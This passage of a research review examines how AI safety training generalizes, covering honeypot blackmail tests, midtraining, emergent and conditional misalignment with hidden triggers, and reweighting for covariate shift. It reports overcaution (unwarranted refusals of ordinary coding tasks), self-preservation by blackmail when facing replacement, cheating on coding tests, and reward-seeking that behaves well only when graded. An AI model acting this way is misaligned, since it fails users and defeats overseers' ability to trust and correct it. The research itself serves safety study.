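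In a second test, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), then fine-tuned it on a generic set of chats. The stories weren't about blackmail or other honeypots, but the model misbehaved much less than one that wasn't trained on them. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the simpler idea that any extra text about well-behaved AIs helps. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which properties of the stories matter.

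Their case against the rival explanations is less complete. They ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model and found that it improved alignment, even in a version that had not read the constitution documents. They take this as evidence that neither behavioural training nor training on other tasks caused the problem. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training in coding or tool use can make a model less safe.

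### Documents with and without demonstrations

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much less transfer from documents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, about AIs that choose the aligned action in some scenario. They trained another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

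On multiple-choice questions about the kinds of scenario in the documents, the version that had read about aligned AIs scored highest and the one that had read about misaligned AIs scored lowest, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which resemble the documents a little less. In chat tests, the two versions that had read documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version that had read none. On a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs involving human well-being, the version that had read about misaligned AIs did best. In agentic tests, which included covert rule-breaking and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

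This is evidence against a broad version of the fallback hypothesis, because changing the documents about AIs that a model was trained on made no overall difference to how it acted as an agent. However, the impossible coding problems resemble the coding tasks the models had just trained on, so they hardly count as inputs that training didn't cover. The blackmail test is closer to Anthropic's honeypots, and there the documents about aligned AIs helped more than those about misaligned AIs, though models trained on either kind did substantially better than models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave.

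The lack of safety training may explain much of the difference between the two companies' results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested documents and demonstrations separately and together. The documents discussed a model spec (a developer's statement of how a model should behave) that gave reasons for not clinging to self-preservation. The demonstrations were single-turn chats that followed the spec. In the test, as before, an email agent learns that the company may replace it.

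Training on documents and then chats reduced the misalignment rate from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Training on chats that included the model's written reasoning, without the documents first, left rates of 48 and 14 percent. If documents mainly affect what a model learns from later demonstrations, OpenAI's models were trained on too few demonstrations afterward for the documents to have much effect.

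Li and colleagues also increased the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. With written reasoning, chats alone eventually brought Qwen3-32B's misalignment close to zero, about as low as with the documents. Each setting had only one training run, but this is clear evidence that training on single-turn chat can make a model behave well in a long task with tools. Claude 4's failure therefore doesn't mean that chat data can't transfer to agents, since the content and quantity of the chats also matter. Li and colleagues, like OpenAI, measured behaviour, so it's unknown whether the documents changed which parts of the model the chats trained.

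### From health to other domains

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested transfer between subject areas. They generated difficult conversations in twelve domains and rewarded responses for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations made up 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard data. They trained a baseline model with the same amount of compute on standard data alone. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were significant.

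In the most demanding test, they limited the 5 percent to conversations about health and evaluated the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, its alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

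The training conversations alone did not produce the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of trait conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model did no better than the baseline on any of ten evaluations. This model and the one that improved were trained on the same prompts, which presumably activated much the same parts of the network at the start of training, but the different rewards changed the weights in different ways.

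Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that the model has general traits that influence its behaviour in many domains. They looked for signs of this in the test scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average. A single component accounted for 28 percent of the variance, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. This is consistent with a partly shared cause, but we can't tell from test scores whether that cause is a common feature or circuit. The health data was also closer to the tests than its subject suggests, because a model that learns to admit it can't verify a medical study is practising the kind of honesty that the deception tests measure.

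In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with open data on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the mixture-of-experts models in the routing studies above. Good behaviour can therefore transfer across subjects in a mixture-of-experts model. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

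### Two studies of agents

The studies so far tested whether safety training carries over to other settings. Two others tested whether a model stays safe when developers later train it to be a more useful agent, and their results appear to conflict.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. The table shows the web browsing results before and after fine-tuning.

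| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but only Llama refused less often. The share of harmful tasks that Qwen neither refused nor completed fell from 83 to 30 percent. Most of the increase in Qwen's harmful behaviour therefore came from getting better at operating websites. The evidence that fine-tuning reduces refusals is stronger in coding, where refusal rates fell in all five models tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 20 to 3 percent, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40 to 37 percent.

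*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as a user asking for a larger dose of a patient's medication without saying how much. A safe agent asks or checks, but a typical open model picked a number. The four chat models in the study had all been through their developers' safety training, yet before any further training they scored between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.

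Plaut trained these four models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and defined the persistence of safety as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Safety}(S,H)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}{\mathrm{Safety}(S)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ stands for safety training alone, $H$ for helpfulness training alone and $S,H$ for one after the other. If the safety score were 2.5 after $S$ and 1.5 after $H$, a persistence of 84 percent would mean a score of 2.34 after both. The average was in fact 84 percent, on tasks the models hadn't trained on. In the opposite order, safety training wiped out nearly all of the gains in helpfulness. Plaut thinks it unlikely that the helpfulness training was simply too weak to undo anything, but has not ruled this out.

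The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of safety. Hahm and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests. Their demonstrations all showed an agent starting the task, which makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks had all begun with "I cannot". Harmless and harmful browsing tasks also look similar to the model at that point, so training on one probably overlaps heavily with the other. In Plaut's tasks, a careful agent can still be helpful. For example, checking the records before changing a dose can earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data.

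The setting in which a model learned to be safe may also matter. Plaut taught safety on tasks with tools, then helpfulness on the same tasks. The refusals that Hahm and colleagues saw disappear came from the original developers' training, which may well have been mostly chat. If safety learned in chat is more fragile in agents, safety learned on tool tasks should survive Hahm and colleagues' fine-tuning better, but neither study tested this. Plaut's tasks are also closer to the ledger example, where refusing the whole job would be useless. The low starting scores suggest that ordinary safety training wouldn't be enough there.

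Plaut offers no mechanistic explanation. Hahm and colleagues examined their models' activations, though mainly to explain a remedy. Starting Llama's responses with "I can't" made the fine-tuned agent refuse every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22 to 10 percent. They then searched automatically for opening phrases that would interfere less with harmless tasks. To see how these phrases work, they trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless tasks using the model's activations. On harmful tasks, the probe's score at the final tokens was low in the fine-tuned agents and much higher when the prompt ended with one of the phrases. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at those tokens also triggered refusals. The agents evidently could still refuse, but the requests no longer triggered a refusal. Hahm and colleagues don't show which parts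 of the network the fine-tuning changed to cause this.

### Does distance predict failure?

OpenAI's documents had less effect on tests that were further from them in subject and format, but Anthropic's advice data worked better than data that was much closer to the test, so distance alone does not explain both results.

The advice result depends heavily on the quality of the responses. To produce them, Claude first wrote a response with extra instructions in the system prompt and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate after training on the advice data was 19 percent, compared with 3 percent for near-test data produced in roughly the same way, with extra instructions but no rewriting. There was also about ten times as much near-test data, so a fair comparison would need the same number of tokens and rewritten responses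 for both kinds of prompt. The evidence so far suggests that good distant data can work better than mediocre near data, but distant data may still work less well when the responses are equally good.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues poses a more basic problem for predicting transfer from distance, because identical chat training generalized differently depending on which documents the model had trained on first. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about different specs. Both specs prescribed the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by loyalty to American culture. They then trained both models on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone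 had a weaker effect.

The distance between the cheese chats and a question about fashion is the same for both models, but the models learned different things from the chats. This is consistent with an explanation based on pathway overlap, because gradients depend on the model's weights as well as the inputs. Documents that link cream cheese to affordability could give a chat about cheese and a question about fashion a shared feature that they would otherwise lack.

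None of these experiments measured overlap. The researchers classified their data as near or far by its appearance, and the advice dataset may be closer to the honeypots inside the model than its format suggests, since both involve working out why a tempting shortcut is wrong. One could check by computing the gradient of the honeypot score on advice examples and on near-test examples before training, then comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. If the advice data had low overlap and still worked, that would be evidence against the pathway account. If its overlap were high, the result would only show that appearance is a poor guide to overlap.

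### Varied training and reward-seeking

Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied safety data, and the experiment with unused tools supports this recommendation. But varied training can also favour unwanted strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

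A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model solves each of $N$ environments either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy that works in all of them, and both earn the same reward. At the start, the trick is 100 times as likely. Over the whole run, training multiplies the odds of the general strategy by $e^6$, because it learns from every environment. Each trick learns from only one environment and gains a factor of $e^{6/N}$. The final odds of the general strategy against the trick are

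$$\frac{1}{100}\,e^{6-6/N}.$$

With two environments, the odds of the general strategy against the trick are 0.2, so the trick still dominates. With ten, they are about 2.2, so the general strategy dominates even though the total amount of training is the same. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

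The calculation assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others. It applies equally to honesty and reward-seeking, since both are general strategies. Varied training could therefore spread either one, depending on which is more common at the start and which earns more reward. If graders sometimes reward dishonest answers, reward-seeking has the advantage.

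Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers another, then observed whose preferences the models followed. When they tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training, later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research also reports that training GPT-OSS-120B to exploit flaws in its grading raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percent. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. These studies show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't test the prediction because they didn't vary the diversity of the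 training environments.

Good results on honeypots are hard to interpret because a reward-seeking model could produce them too. A model that has learned to please its grader would decline to blackmail anyone if it suspected a test, just as a model that had learned why blackmail is wrong would. The two would behave differently only when they thought nobody was grading them. A test without the right cues would also miss conditional misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it.

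## Behaviour that depends on cues from the training data

Fine-tuning data usually fits more than one rule. If every refusal in a safety dataset responds to a short chat message, the data fits both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in short chat messages". The second rule depends on a cue, a feature of the prompt that accompanied the behaviour in training but isn't the reason for it. A model that learned the second rule would do well on chat tests but could still make the improper transfer in the ledger example.

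A single linear unit can show how training produces such rules. Suppose the output measures bad behaviour, the first activation is 1 for every prompt, and the second is 1 only for prompts that look like code. Training starts with the weights at zero and raises the output to 1 on examples of bad code, which have activations $(1,1)$. The weights end at $(0.5,0.5)$, so some of the bad behaviour spreads to prompts without code, which get an output of 0.5.

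If the data also contains good chat examples, with activations $(1,0)$ and a target of 0, the only weights that fit everything are $(0,1)$. The unit then outputs 0 on chat prompts and still outputs 1 on code prompts, whatever the proportion of chat in the data. If the unit is instead trained on the chat examples after the bad code, the weights move from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0,0.5)$, so it outputs the correct 0 on chat but still outputs 0.5 on code.

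### Emergent misalignment and the persona feature

In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced the effect to a shared feature. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, they found a feature whose activity rose notably more after training on wrong answers than on right ones. They called it the "misaligned persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's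 activations produced misaligned answers. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code, but reduced it less after training on bad legal information. Training on incorrect car advice can therefore affect answers about money by strengthening a feature that influences both.

Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models by steering single features. They also found that misalignment training suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some weakened features can realign a model, so the persona feature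 is only part of the mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly.

A prompt can also activate the persona feature without any narrow fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's post, found that the feature is activated most strongly by jailbreaks meant to change the character the model is playing. A fine-tuned model might therefore behave well until a prompt activates the feature.

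### Clean tests and hidden triggers

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in models that had been through common remedies for emergent misalignment. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a judge model flagged the misaligned answers. They then repeated the questions with cues from the training data in the prompt. The table gives some of their results.

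| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Coding-style system prompt | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Coding-style system prompt | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Coding-style system prompt | near 0% | 0.41% |
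| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Statement that the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was harmless. The model trained on it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. It also gave misaligned answers to questions about making money in the maritime industry (4.3 percent) and a seafood dinner party (1.4 percent). None of these questions asked for a recipe, so the cue triggered broader misbehaviour than the training data had shown. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

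The coding-style system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python string and contained nothing malicious. Diluting the insecure code had little effect under this prompt. Cutting its share of the data from 90 to 20 percent reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate only from 25.0 to 22.3 percent, much as the linear unit would suggest. GPT-4.1's rate fell further, from 43.3 to 31.2 percent. On some questions, though, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, which the linear unit can't explain.

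Training on good chat after the insecure code worked far better than mixing the two. With coding-style prompts, 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned. That is ten times the rate without the cue, but only about ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated on two of the eight questions, so most of the correction evidently reached these prompts too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case with worse results. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, chat safety training removed a model's misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70 percent of it on some agentic ones.

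Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train the model with a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as one calling the model a malicious assistant, and leave the prompt out in deployment. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit. But GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code this way gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the unmodified model or on one trained on secure code.

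The triggers can be hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did with the inoculation prompt, and often did even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. All these tests included a formatting instruction that had accompanied the 90 answers. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own responses. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, its misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 11.6 percent after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on another model's.

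### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

A model can pick up a cue from fine-tuning data that contains no malicious examples. Developers assemble this data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own patterns of wording and format. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to link those patterns to the behaviour. They built one tool to find such links and another to trace them to the data.

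The first tool, SURF, needs only a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and the ability to send prompts to the model. It starts from a large list of prompt attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "is about cars". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five attributes each, and a judge scores the target model's responses from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

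$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes of saved prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. If one attribute occurs in saved prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70, and another occurs only in one that scored 90, the next round draws the first 240/90, or about 2.7 times, as often. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on leading models from late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all of 20 attempts but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?", so the error depended on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task that mentioned invoices and vouchers, calling it dangerous and probably illegal.

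In the search for unwarranted refusals, all 75 final prompts produced one from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1. The rate was 13 percent for Gemini 3 and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. SURF selects prompts that cause failures, so these percentages don't measure how often users meet such refusals. But when the researchers reworded each of the most effective prompts 20 times, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of responses, so they weren't just flukes of wording.

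The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a model whose developers published theirs. It works backwards from a bad response:

1. A language model lists attributes of the response and picks those most responsible for the failure.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It counts which kinds of prompt those training responses answered.
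4. The attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 matches to prompts with elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Such a match is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the data and retrained the model. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had also learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples reduced these false denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the model still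 rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. Removing the whole dataset that taught the model to push back against users made it less likely to contradict them in general, so the cue's effect also depended on examples in other formats.

An even simpler cue was a maths problem in two parts. The training data had more than 100,000 of these, and 93 percent of their solutions ended with a phrase expressing hope that the answer was correct. Models trained on versions of the data without the phrase never used it, and how often the other models used it varied with the proportion of examples that had it. These experiments are good evidence that the data caused the behaviour. They concern supervised fine-tuning, but later DPO and reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the cues that Tülu 3 had learned; some grew weaker and others stronger.

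Putting more text before a question also weakened the cue's effect. Tülu 3 denied true claims about inventions less often after several earlier exchanges, even when those exchanges were training examples that rejected false ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the format the model had learned was a short, isolated question. A model that learns to refuse from short questions might likewise refuse less reliably forty steps into a ledger task, although nobody tested this.

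### Mismatched prompts as a confounder

Cue-dependence complicates research on emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, note that if a behaviour disappears when the test prompt differs from the training prompt, the model may have failed to learn it or may have learned it only for the training prompt, which they call conditionalization. In several of their seven setups, fixed prompts irrelevant to the task also suppressed what the model had learned. Even training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may therefore come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

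As a check, Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, which made the cue less consistent. Desired behaviours that the fixed prompt had suppressed mostly returned, but unwanted behaviours often did too. They can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the mismatch. They used one training run per condition, and in one setup irrelevant prompts made the learned behaviours generalise better.

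But mismatch probably doesn't explain everything. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that real inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Strong inoculation prompts reduced it from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less in three models, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present in the test.

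The objection is less of a problem for Dubiński and colleagues' main claim, that misalignment depends on the prompt. The main risk to that claim is that the cue would make any model misbehave, but the unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt, and models trained on secure code gave almost none under the teaching prompt.

Differences in response length can also make realignment look more effective than it is. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery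 disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. Very low misalignment rates also need some caution because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scores shift substantially when researchers re-score identical answers with a different judge or threshold.

### Evidence about internal pathways

The experiments show that adding a cue can change a model's behaviour while the weights and the underlying question stay the same. Some part of the network must respond to the cue, but the bad behaviour need not have its own pathway. Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning has an unconditional component, which the remedies remove, and a conditional one, which partly survives. They note that earlier research found distinct directions for broad and narrow misalignment, but their own experiments measured only behaviour.

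The linear unit shows why a cue-dependent behaviour that remains after training is weak evidence for separate pathways. When the chat examples come second, the overlap from a chat prompt to a code prompt is 100 percent, because every reduction in the output on chat reduces the output on code by the same amount. But the output starts at 1 on code prompts and 0.5 on chat prompts, so when it reaches 0 on chat and training stops, it is still 0.5 on code. A language model can likewise run out of training signal once it answers ordinary chat prompts well.

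Another possibility is that the cue switches on a shared feature. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to be malicious when a prompt began with a trigger and helpful when the same prompt lacked it. In Qwen2.5-14B, activity along an "evil" direction stayed near its normal level without the trigger and rose sharply with it, and responses were more malicious when the direction was more active. Su and colleagues stress that their internal evidence is correlational, but if the direction does cause the behaviour, prompts with and without the trigger could differ at an early step and share most of the later processing.

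Activations seem to predict which prompts work as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it produces activations like those of the inoculation prompt, and that similar wording is only a partial guide. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to measuring pathway overlap. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of a test prompt's activation vector lay along the main directions of the training prompts. When the overlap was greater, the test prompt's activations at its last token tended to change during fine-tuning in ways more similar to those of the training prompts. This result relates activations to changes in activations, so it doesn't show that low overlap protects a behaviour from correction.

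To test that, researchers could compute gradients for a model trained on insecure code, before the corrective chat training. For each test question, with and without the coding-style prompt, they would use the gradients to estimate how much a training step on the chat examples would lower the odds of a misaligned answer. If separate pathways protect the behaviour, the questions with the smallest predicted drop should keep the most misalignment after correction, adjusting for how misaligned each answer was at the start. Researchers could start with the two questions on which GPT-4o still misbehaved and use the other six as controls.

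A second experiment could show whether the cue acts through the persona feature. Researchers would remove that feature's direction from a conditionally misaligned model while it answers prompts containing the cue. If the misbehaviour stops and the model otherwise works normally, the cue probably depends on the shared feature. If the misbehaviour continues, the cue probably acts through another route. The cue has to be present during the measurement, because a dormant mechanism can look the same as an absent one. The unmodified model should also be run on the same prompts, since any system prompt changes the activations. Even with these controls, the result depends on which direction is removed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one by subtracting the average activations of aligned responses from those of misaligned ones, and cautions that this direction may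 also reflect differences in content or style.

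## Covariate shift and the conditions for correcting it

Safety data may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. A developer who has some agentic examples, but far fewer than deployment will produce, might compensate by giving each one more weight in the training loss. This correction is exact under certain conditions. Those conditions are hard to meet even when the weights are computed from text, and they are easier to violate unnoticed when the weights are computed from activations or expert routing.

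### The reweighting identity

Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the deployment distribution and $y$ the right response to an input $x$. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied the case now known as covariate shift, in which

$$p(x)\neq q(x)\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x).$$

Take a fixed model and let $\ell$ be its loss. This could be the training loss, or simply 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The deployment risk $R_q$ is the average loss in deployment:

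$$\begin{aligned}
R_q&=\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell\mid x]\\
&=\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell\mid x]\\
&=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\ell\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\mathbb{E}_q$ are averages over training and deployment, and $w(x)$ is the density ratio, or importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation for continuous inputs. The identity holds for every model, so minimising the weighted training loss also minimises deployment risk, apart from sampling error.

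Replacing $\mathbb{E}_q$ with $\mathbb{E}_p$ is valid only if the right response to each input is the same in training and deployment. This condition fails if the right response depends on something missing from the input. For example, the same instruction to move money between two accounts may be legitimate at one company and forbidden at another. The condition can also fail if the mix of users changes. If attackers become more common, an ambiguous question about malware is more likely to come from one, and the best answer may change. Kimura and Hino describe a different model for such cases, called target shift, in which the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. The correct weights are then ratios of label frequencies.

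Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ requires $p(x)$ to be positive wherever $q(x)$ is, so the support of the training distribution must include every input that deployment can produce.

### An example with chat and agents

Suppose a model's safety data is mostly chat, but its users mostly run it as an agent.

| | Chat | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 95% | 5% |
| Share of deployment | 40% | 60% |
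| Failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42 | 0.60/0.05 = 12 |

The model fails on $0.95\times1\%+0.05\times20\%=1.95\%$ of training inputs but on $0.40\times1\%+0.60\times20\%=12.4\%$ of deployment inputs. Weighting the training failures gives the deployment figure:

$$0.95\times0.42\times1\%+0.05\times12\times20\%=12.4\%.$$

The cost is precision, because a small part of the data now decides most of the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

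$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]=0.95\times0.42^2+0.05\times12^2\approx7.37$, so the effective sample size is about 14 percent of the data, or roughly 1,360 out of 10,000 examples. Even this is too high, because the formula ignores the losses and most of the failures are among the examples with a weight of 12. The standard error of the weighted failure rate is about 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could match with about 760 examples drawn from deployment.

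Kimura and Hino describe ways to make the weights less extreme, such as raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the example gives weights of 0.65 and 3.5 and increases the effective sample size to 62 percent. But it also reduces the agentic tasks' share of the total weight from 60 to 22 percent, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 12.4 to 5.2 percent.

The weights in the example are exact because the shares are known. Real developers have to estimate them, and *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* points out that there is no known unbiased way to do so.

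### When training contains no agentic examples

If agentic tasks make up 1 percent of training instead of 5, their weight is 60 and the effective sample size falls to about 280 out of 10,000. At 0.1 percent, the weight is 600 and the effective sample size is 28.

If the training data contains no agent inputs, their weight would be 0.6 divided by 0, which is undefined. However a developer weights the remaining chats, the average failure rate is 1 percent. The true deployment rate could be anything from 0.4 percent, if the model never fails as an agent, to 60.4 percent, if it always does, and the training data would look the same either way. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) therefore requires the training density to stay above some positive minimum everywhere that deployment inputs can occur. Claude 4's harmlessness training,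 which was almost all chat without tools, came close to violating this condition.

Having 5 percent of the data labelled "agentic" doesn't guarantee support either. The example treats all agentic tasks as one type with one failure rate. If the training tasks take three steps and the deployment tasks take forty, the forty-step tasks have no support, and the 20 percent failure rate may not apply to them. Dividing inputs more finely avoids that mistake, but few deployment inputs would then have a match in training, because almost every long context is unique. Johansson and colleagues note that overlap becomes less likely as inputs gain dimensions. Developers therefore have to group inputs, and the weights are right only if the failure rate within each group is the same in training and deployment.

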